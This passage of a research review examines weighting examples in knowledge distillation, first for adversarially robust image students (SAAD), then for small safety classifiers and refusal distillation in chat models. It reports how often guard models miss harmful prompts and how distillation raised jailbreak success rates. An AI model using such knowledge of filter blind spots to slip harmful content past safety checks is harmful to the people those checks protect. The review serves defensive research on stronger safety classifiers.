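Lee and Chung took their 15 teachers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, and found that the strongest ones often produced poor students. The table shows four of these teachers, each named after its paper's first author. All the students are ResNet-18 networks trained with RSLAD.

| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy | Late drop in student's PGD accuracy | Adversarial variance | Transferable examples |
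|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen2021LTD (smaller version) | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points | 0.006 | 98% |
| Rebuffi2021 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points | 0.027 | 68% |
| Bartoldson2024 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points | 0.083 | 20% |
| Gowal2021 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points | 0.306 | 15% |

The capacity gap, the usual explanation, does not fit these results well. Four of the 15 teachers have the same architecture and about 36 million parameters each, yet their students' robust accuracy, averaged over six distillation methods, ranged from 41.8% to 48.5%.

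Every ineffective teacher gave nearly all its probability to one class, even on images that fooled the student. Lee and Chung argue that soft labels normally protect a student from overfitting, but that labels this confident lose that benefit and behave like hard labels.

To measure the effect, they split the expected loss under attack into three parts:

expected loss = noise in the labels + bias + variance

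The variance measures how much the student's predictions depend on its training images. Lee and Chung trained separate students on two halves of CIFAR-10, attacked each one and compared their outputs. If ŷ is one student's output and ȳ is the rescaled geometric mean of both, the variance is the average of KL(ȳ‖ŷ), which is zero when the students agree. For example, if two students under attack give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, ȳ gives it 0.75 and the variance is 0.11.

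Students of confident teachers had higher variance and overfitted more. A second experiment suggests that the confidence was the cause. Lee and Chung took Rebuffi2021, a teacher that normally produces good students, and mixed increasing proportions of the true label into its soft labels. Variance rose steadily as the targets became more confident, even though the teacher and its training images stayed the same.

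### Transferable examples and the SAAD weight

Lee and Chung trace the teacher's confidence to attacks that fool the student but hardly affect the teacher. Let δ_S be the change that attacks the student, δ_T the change that attacks the teacher, and f_T the teacher's output. An image is a transferable adversarial example if

KL(f_T(x + δ_S)‖f_T(x)) ≥ KL(f_T(x + δ_S)‖f_T(x + δ_T))

An adversarial example made against the student counts as transferable if the teacher's output on it is at least as close to the teacher's output on an example made against the teacher as to its output on the original image. Suppose a two-class teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.95 on the original image and 0.60 on the example made against the teacher. If the example made against the student lowers this probability to 0.70, the teacher's output has a divergence of 0.32 from its output on the original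 and 0.02 from its output on the example made against it, so the student's example is transferable. If the probability falls only to 0.93, the divergences are 0.004 and 0.29, and the example is not transferable. The teacher classifies the student's example correctly in both cases, so an attack can count as transferable without making the teacher misclassify the image.

Across the 15 teachers in Lee and Chung's figures, the share of transferable examples has a correlation of 0.94 with the students' robustness, measured by average AutoAttack accuracy. The teacher's own robust accuracy has a correlation of −0.33 with its students' robust accuracy.

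Lee and Chung call the shortage of transferable examples a central cause of failure, but the failure may also partly cause the shortage. Fooling a robust student takes a more meaningful attack, which is more likely to affect the teacher too. With Bartoldson2024 as the teacher, the share of transferable examples rose from 20% to 33% when they improved the student's training, so the share partly depends on the quality of the student.

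Checking the definition during training would require a separate attack on a large teacher for every image. Their method, SAAD, uses a cheaper signal, the teacher's entropy on the student's adversarial example:

wᵢ = H(f_T(xᵢ + δ_S,ᵢ))

The weight multiplies the loss from AdaAD and IGDM. In the two-class example, a teacher output of 0.70 gives a weight of 0.61, 0.93 gives 0.25, and 0.999 gives 0.008.

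Entropy is an imperfect substitute for the definition. A randomly chosen transferable image has higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-transferable one about 77% of the time. Lee and Chung also prove that an image's transferability score, the left side of the definition minus the right, is at least H + ln m, where m is the smallest probability in the teacher's output under its own attack. With ten classes, H is at most 2.3, so if m is 0.001, the bound is at most 2.3 − 6.9 = −4.6, which is too low to show whether the score is positive. They acknowledge this and describe the weight as a heuristic.

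### AutoAttack results

The table shows AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The results for the first two teachers are averages over three runs.

| Method | Bartoldson2024 teacher | Gowal2021 teacher | Chen2021LTD teacher (larger version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 41.66% | 40.79% | 48.78% |
| IAD | 41.80% | 40.70% | 48.67% |
| RSLAD | 44.42% | 40.57% | 50.58% |
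| IGDM | 44.94% | 44.76% | 52.55% |
| SAAD | 50.34% | 50.35% | 52.69% |

With the two confident teachers, none of the earlier methods in the table matched the 46.46% that TRADES reached without a teacher. SAAD beat IGDM by more than five points and TRADES by almost four. With the Chen2021LTD teacher, which provides many transferable examples, SAAD's lead over IGDM was only 0.14 points.

Weighting accounts for only part of these gains. SAAD also averages the student's parameters over the later epochs, and the other methods in the table do not. When Lee and Chung added this averaging to the other methods with the Gowal2021 teacher, IGDM rose from 44.76% to 48.18%, which reduced SAAD's lead from 5.6 points to 2.2. Adding averaging to the other methods might also reduce SAAD's lead with Bartoldson2024 or over TRADES, but Lee and Chung do not report those comparisons. The 0.14-point lead with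 Chen2021LTD might disappear.

SAAD also leaves the weights at their raw values, so a confident teacher shrinks all the student's updates. Smaller updates alone could reduce overfitting, but a control experiment makes this a less likely explanation for SAAD's robustness. Lee and Chung weighted images by the teacher's entropy on the original image, which should also shrink the updates. With the Gowal2021 teacher, the student reached 47.85%, no better than IGDM with parameter averaging and 2.5 points below SAAD. SAAD's weights seem to help because they reflect how the teacher responds to the attack.

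They also added the weight to older methods. ARD's accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, another strong gradient-based attack, rose from 42.22% to 50.39%. Averaging alone had raised it to 47.68%, so if the weighted version also used averaging, weighting may explain only about a third of the total gain.

The results were similar in other settings, though the gains varied. With MobileNetV2 as the student and Bartoldson2024 as the teacher, SAAD reached 49.88% accuracy under AutoAttack and IGDM reached 43.57%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by two points. SAAD led IGDM by 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.9 on TinyImageNet. The other methods had no parameter averaging in these comparisons either.

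A team that can choose its teacher may not need boundary weighting. IGDM reached 53.45% robust accuracy with the smaller Chen2021LTD teacher, three points more than SAAD achieved with Bartoldson2024. Yet the robust accuracy of Bartoldson2024 itself is 17 points higher than that of Chen2021LTD. Lee and Chung reply that engineers often cannot choose their teacher and rarely know beforehand whether it will be effective.

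### Does training on transferable examples alone work?

Lee and Chung also tested image selection, using Bartoldson2024 as the teacher and RSLAD as the method. They trained a student on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs, then split the images into transferable and non-transferable groups and trained on only one group for the remaining 110 epochs.

| Images used after epoch 90 | Number | Accuracy on unaltered images | AutoAttack accuracy |
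|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 84.28% | 44.42% |
| Transferable only | 4,839 | 80.70% | 44.00% |
| Non-transferable only | 45,161 | 83.93% | 43.05% |

Training on fewer than a tenth of the images preserved nearly all the robust accuracy and worked better than training on the rest. But the student had already trained for 90 epochs on the full set, so these images might not be enough to train a student from the start. The test also had no random group of 4,839 images for comparison, so it is unclear how much the choice of images contributed. Dropping the non-transferable images lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.6 points, which is a reason to reduce their weight rather than remove them.

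A variant, SAAD-C, uses those images for ordinary distillation instead. It adds a loss on the original images, giving more weight to those on which the teacher stays confident under attack. With the Gowal2021 teacher, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 83.69% to 86.39%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 50.35% to 49.72%. Raising the strength of the extra loss from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced AutoAttack accuracy to 40.78%.

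### Shifted data and attacks without gradients

The next tests used the Gowal2021 teacher. They covered images from a different source, images with added noise or blur, attacks not used in the student's training, and black-box attacks, which query the model without access to its gradients.

| Test | RSLAD | IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted images, no attack | 74.97% | 71.19% | 74.47% |
| Shifted images, attacked | 27.25% | 30.40% | 35.36% |
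| Other types of attack | 20.77% | 24.83% | 27.19% |
| RayS (black-box) | 48.21% | 49.67% | 55.47% |
| Square (black-box) | 50.89% | 52.01% | 58.61% |
| SPSA (black-box) | 52.93% | 53.83% | 60.00% |

SAAD kept its advantage in every test that involved an attack. It did slightly worse than RSLAD on shifted images without an attack, so this experiment does not show that its weighting improves robustness to shifted data in general.

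The black-box results also help to rule out illusory robustness like GAIRAT's. The black-box attacks, which don't need gradients, left SAAD's accuracy at 55% or more, compared with 50.35% under AutoAttack. If SAAD had only hidden useful gradients, they should have succeeded more often than AutoAttack. RSLAD and IGDM again had no parameter averaging, which may account for some of SAAD's lead in these tests.

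### What this implies for disagreement weights

SAAD gives little weight to images on which the attack fools the student while the teacher stays confident, and these are often the images on which the two models disagree most. The table illustrates this with three hypothetical attacked images, each with two possible classes. The scores are probabilities of the true class, and the last four columns give each image's share of the total gradient on the student's logit under forward KL.

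| Teacher | Student | Uniform | Weighted by score gap | Weighted by student entropy | SAAD weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 53% | 69% | 37% | 9% |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 31% | 24% | 22% | 61% |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 17% | 7% | 41% | 30% |

The student is badly wrong about the first two images. Weighting by disagreement gives the most weight to the first, where the teacher stays confident, while SAAD gives the most weight to the second, where the attack reduces the teacher's confidence. The student's output is the same for both images, so its entropy cannot distinguish them.

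If Lee and Chung are right, disagreement weights would concentrate adversarial training on the images that cause the most overfitting, and could make the student less robust. This is an inference, as they did not train a student with disagreement weights. Large disagreements may be less harmful with a teacher like Chen2021LTD, for which nearly all examples are transferable. Lee and Chung's own weights made little difference with that teacher.

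SAAD still favours a decision boundary, but the teacher's rather than the student's. Teacher entropy was a poor basis for selecting positions in Tavor's experiment on ordinary text, probably because it means something different there. On an attacked image, high teacher entropy can mean that the attack exploits a weakness the teacher and student share.

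## Does it help small safety classifiers catch what they miss?

A limited search found no direct test of whether disagreement or uncertainty weights help a small safety classifier. The closest studies either distil classifiers without weighting examples this way or distil chat models, but they give some idea of which misses the weights could fix.

A small safety classifier is meant to screen every input to a language model. Current open guard models, which are language models trained to recognise harmful prompts, have 1 to 9 billion parameters. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) note in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* that these models take seconds per prompt on an ordinary processor. One of their student models, DistilBERT, has 66 million parameters and took about 24 milliseconds on a six-core desktop computer.

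A student trained on a large model's risk scores can screen live traffic by itself or send the prompts it flags to a larger model for a second check.

### Weights centred on the threshold

With a second check, false alarms do little harm, so the operator can set a low threshold. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.01. The usual uncertainty weight, 4q(1 − q), peaks at a risk score of 0.5, so it gives the most weight to messages that this filter already flags.

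The correction described earlier shifts the student's logit by the threshold's logit. It is easier to calculate with odds. If t is the threshold, the weight is

r = [q/(1 − q)] / [t/(1 − t)]

w = 4r/(1 + r)²

This equals 1 when the student's score is exactly at the threshold, and falls on both sides.

| Student's score | Weight, threshold 0.5 | Weight, threshold 0.1 | Weight, threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
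| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.01. The teacher scores one harmful message 0.03 and the student scores it 0.005, so the student misses it. The teacher scores a second message 0.80 and the student scores it 0.50, so both flag it. Under uniform distillation, the gradients on the student's logit have sizes 0.025 and 0.30, so the second message has 12 times the influence of the first, even though the student gets only the first wrong. Weighting by 4q(1 − q) increases the ratio to about 600. With weights centred on 0.01, the first message has almost twice the influence of the second.

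The calculation assumes that the teacher's low scores are accurate. If the teacher cannot distinguish a probability of 0.03 from one of 0.005, the centred weights mostly amplify noise. Operators often choose the threshold after training, to keep false alarms below some limit, so the training loop needs a running estimate of the threshold, such as the score that only 1% of harmless validation messages exceed.

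### Can examples far from the threshold teach more?

One objection to centring the weights on the threshold is that a message is either harmful or harmless, so a score of 0.01 reflects the student's uncertainty rather than a slight degree of harm. Examples far from the threshold can still teach the student to tell harmful messages from harmless ones. By this argument, training should concentrate on scores near 0.5, where a true label provides the most information. If the scores are calibrated, a label provides 1 bit at a score of 0.5 but only 0.08 bits at 0.01.

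The operator needs correct verdicts, and some of what a student learns from its teacher doesn't change any verdict. If a filter flags messages at a score of 0.01, raising a harmful message's score from 0.009 to 0.011 prevents a miss, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 makes no difference. In a calibrated student, harmful messages are also nine times as common among those scored 0.009 as among those scored 0.001, so a message just below the threshold is more likely to be a miss than one far below it.

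Which argument is stronger depends on how much each update changes the student's scores on other messages. If an update changes scores only slightly, it can correct verdicts only near the threshold. If it teaches the student a general feature of harmful messages, training on an example at 0.5 may move many other messages across the threshold. Neither argument is enough to predict how a particular student will behave.

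The objection is strongest for confident misses. If the teacher scores a message 0.95 and the student scores it 0.0001, a weight centred on 0.01 is 0.04, so the student's worst errors have little influence on training. An even mix with the uniform loss raises that weight to 0.52. Someone paying for human labels has to choose which examples to label, but an engineer who already has the teacher's scores can train on examples both near the boundary and far from it.

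### A "selective" method that selects no examples

*Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes ADRAG, a 149-million-parameter guard developed at Apple and trained with "selective knowledge distillation". "Selective" refers to how each epoch updates the models, not to which examples they train on, so the guard is not a test of example selection.

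A schedule sets which models are updated in each epoch. The teacher trains alone first, so that the student does not learn from an unreliable model. Both models then train together, and finally the student trains alone while the teacher stays fixed. In the last two stages, the student minimises ordinary KL divergence without sample weights.

ADRAG also looks up similar labelled prompts in a database and adds them to the input. For example, the database might help it recognise "I Deserve to Bleed" as a song title rather than a statement about self-harm. The search for hard examples happens here, in training the teacher. A separate language model rewrites retrieved prompts, and earns a reward when the teacher misclassifies the result:

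reward = 1 − (teacher's probability for the true class)

The reward is zero if the teacher is right. A harmful rewrite that the teacher scores 0.10 earns 0.90, while one it scores 0.45 earns 0.55. The search therefore favours the teacher's confident mistakes over examples near its boundary.

Distillation helped the small model, closing about three quarters of the F1 gap between a directly trained model of its size and the teacher, which has 395 million parameters. F1 combines misses and false alarms. Averaged over ten safety benchmarks, the distilled model scored 0.821, the teacher 0.831 and the directly trained model 0.792. Direct training scored lower than distillation even though Guo and colleagues tried 600 combinations of settings for it and 100 for distillation.

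None of the four ablation studies compares the schedule with ordinary distillation from a fixed teacher, so the schedule's contribution is unknown. One study varies the balance between the KL loss and the loss on true labels, and a 60:40 mix works best. Changing that balance changes the target for all examples together, so the result gives no evidence about weighting some examples more than others.

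### Misses that the teacher shares

Cruz Filho and colleagues report how many harmful prompts the filters miss. Their teacher, Llama Guard 3 8B, labelled about 97,000 prompts as safe or as belonging to one of seven harmful categories. The students trained on these labels instead of risk scores. The test set had 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, with labels that did not come from the teacher. Every model used a threshold of 0.5.

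| Model | Harmful prompts missed | Share missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 1,520 | 26.4% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (student) | 1,683 | 29.2% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT (student) | 1,319 | 22.9% | 10.3% |

Each of these three models missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts. A much smaller network that Cruz Filho and colleagues used for ablations missed 51%. Some of the recorded misses may be labelling errors, because the researchers converted the labels from other category systems and did not check the result against human judgement.

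The counts don't show how many prompts the teacher and a student both missed. For DistilBERT, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 1,319. If the two models' errors were independent, both would have missed about 348 of the same prompts. The true number is probably larger, because the student learned from the teacher's verdicts and some prompts are hard for any model.

When the teacher and student both miss a harmful prompt, as with the new scam trick in the first table of examples, no measure of their disagreement can find the miss. Suppose both score the prompt 0.02, which is high enough to flag it at a threshold of 0.01 but not at 0.5. Because the scores match, training on the teacher's score gives a gradient of zero, and a larger weight leaves it at zero. Training on the teacher's verdict is slightly worse, since "safe" sets the target to 0 and pushes the student's score down from 0.02.

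Finding these misses requires information from outside the two models. Cruz Filho and colleagues had such information for two collections of prompts that are harmful by design. When the teacher labeled one of these prompts safe, they checked a smaller guard model and then the prompt's original label. This corrected about 150 labels, and they dropped another 90 prompts that neither source resolved. They also added the missing category to 1,711 prompts containing personal information. With all these corrections, the small ablation network caught 48.7% of harmful prompts in a single run, up from 47.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

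The same counts show that a student can catch harmful prompts its teacher misses. DistilBERT missed 201 fewer harmful prompts than the teacher, so it must have caught at least 201 that the teacher let through. It also flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts as the teacher did, so part of this advantage may come from a tendency to flag more prompts in general.

### Weighting rare classes

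Only one ingredient of the recipe clearly improved detection, and it was a form of weighting. For each harmful category, Cruz Filho and colleagues multiplied the loss on positive examples by

√(number of negative examples / number of positive examples)

with a cap of 12. A category that makes up 1% of the data gets a weight of about 10. Without these weights, the ablation network caught only 26.0% of harmful prompts instead of 48.7%. However, its false alarms also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%.

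Much of this effect could come from a change in what the threshold means. If positive examples have weight w, the student minimises its loss by multiplying the true odds of harm by w. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a true probability of 1/(1 + w). With w = 10, the weighted filter would behave like an unweighted one with a threshold of about 0.09.

Cruz Filho and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 in both runs, so they cannot separate this effect from better recognition of harmful prompts. They chose not to tune thresholds because their development set had no harmless prompts, and tuning on it would have favoured a threshold that flags too many prompts. Comparing the two networks at the same false-alarm rate would show whether the weights did more than a lower threshold could.

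### Distilling only where the teacher is right

A true label can also determine how much of the teacher's output the student should copy. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) uses labels this way to train a guard called LR-GUARD. The teacher writes one argument that a prompt is safe, another that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. LR-GUARD replaces this text with 32 learned tokens that it processes together, which makes it about 19 times as fast when handling one prompt at a time. It still uses a language model with 8 billion parameters, though, so it isn't a small classifier.

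The student learns to match the teacher's final probabilities and its internal representation of each stage. The weights on these matching losses depend on whether the teacher predicts the true label.

| Part of the teacher's output | Teacher is right | Teacher is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Argument that the prompt is safe | 1 | 0.25 |
| Argument that it is unsafe | 1 | 0.25 |
| Comparison of the arguments | 1 | 0 |
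| Final probabilities | 1 | 0 |

The student also trains on the true label in both cases. If the teacher wrongly scores a harmful prompt 0.05, the student no longer copies that score, and the true label pushes the student's score up. This also corrects misses that the teacher and student share. Unlike disagreement weighting, the method gives no extra weight to prompts that the teacher gets right and the student gets wrong.

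LR-GUARD had a higher F1 score than its teacher in six of nine tests. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the version trained on similar data scored 83.69 and its teacher 82.30. On WildGuardMix, another prompt set, the corresponding scores were 88.87 and 89.10. Islam and colleagues do not list a version without the label check among their analyses, so the gains could come from the true labels, the new architecture or the check itself. The method also needs a true label for every training prompt, which many teams do not have.

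### "Boundary" refusals in chat models

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing "boundary" examples from the training data made two of three student chat models safer than they were before distillation. The researchers collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages. They trained the three smaller students to write the same replies, hoping to make them better at refusing. They then tested each model on 3,150 other prompts, using GPT-4o to judge the answers.

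The table shows the jailbreak success rate, which is the share of prompts that led to an unsafe answer. The teacher's rate was 3.1%.

| Student | Before distillation | Trained on all replies | Trained on "simple" refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on all the replies raised Gemma's rate by 16.6 points. Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's 1.4-point increase was not statistically significant. Training on only simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they started and reduced Gemma's increase to 7 points.

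"Boundary" here describes the wording of a reply, not a score near a threshold. Another language model, Gemma-3-12B, read each prompt and reply and classified the reply. A simple refusal was direct and unambiguous. A boundary refusal was technically safe but close to harmful material, for instance because it discussed a sensitive topic in depth or mentioned dangerous words. The boundary definition also included patterns such as lists and maths questions, which earlier research had linked to weaker safety. Gemma classified 57.2% of the replies as simple, 33.1% as boundary and 9.7% as neither.

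Keeping only simple refusals therefore removed the "neither" group as well, which by definition included replies that complied with a harmful request. It also cut the training set by 43%, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare the filtered set with a random set of the same size. The improvement could come from removing boundary refusals, removing openly unsafe replies or training on less data.

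Other results suggest that boundary refusals are not the only cause. All three student models scored lower on school mathematics after distillation, and training on simple refusals did not restore their scores. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that distilling chat models on harmless tasks can also make them more willing to comply with harmful requests. It identifies the prompt template, the fixed text placed around a user's message, as a factor that worsens the damage.

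The study is only indirect evidence about classifiers. A chat model that copies a long, careful reply may learn to discuss a dangerous topic without learning where the teacher would stop. A classifier learns only a score for the same prompt, so it has no reply to imitate. The result doesn't show that classifiers should avoid training on prompts near their threshold.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would use the same teacher, small student and training prompts throughout, with the teacher providing risk scores. The weights would average 1 in every method, and each method would need several runs with different random seeds. Comparing the following runs would distinguish between the main explanations for any gain.

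| Training run | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Uniform distillation | Provides the baseline |
| Uniform distillation for longer | Tests whether weights only speed up learning |
| Weights based on the score gap | Tests disagreement |
| Weights of 4q(1 − q) | Tests ordinary student uncertainty |
| Weights centred on the threshold | Tests the effect of moving the peak |
| Each set of weights, shuffled among the prompts | Tests whether it matters which prompts get extra weight |

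Shuffling keeps the same weights but assigns them to prompts at random. If the shuffled weights work equally well, the gain does not come from finding the student's weak regions.

The main measure should be the share of harmful prompts that each student catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1%. This gives the uniform student a well-chosen threshold too, so a weighted student cannot score higher just by flagging more prompts. The researchers should set each threshold on one group of harmless prompts and check the false-alarm rate on another.

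The test needs many harmless prompts and many harmful ones. Cruz Filho and colleagues used only 600 harmless prompts. At that size, a 1% false-alarm rate is six false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be 0.4% or 2%. With 10,000 harmless prompts, the standard error falls to 0.1 points. Fewer harmful prompts may be enough. With 5,761 of them and a catch rate near 75%, the standard error of the difference between two students is at most about 0.8 points if their errors are unrelated or tend to coincide.

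The test also needs human labels, and separate results for harmful prompts that the teacher catches and those it misses. Disagreement weights can directly help with the first group, because the teacher's score pulls the student in the right direction. They could hurt performance on the second group. DistilBERT caught at least 201 prompts that its teacher missed, and a student that followed the teacher more closely might miss some of those.
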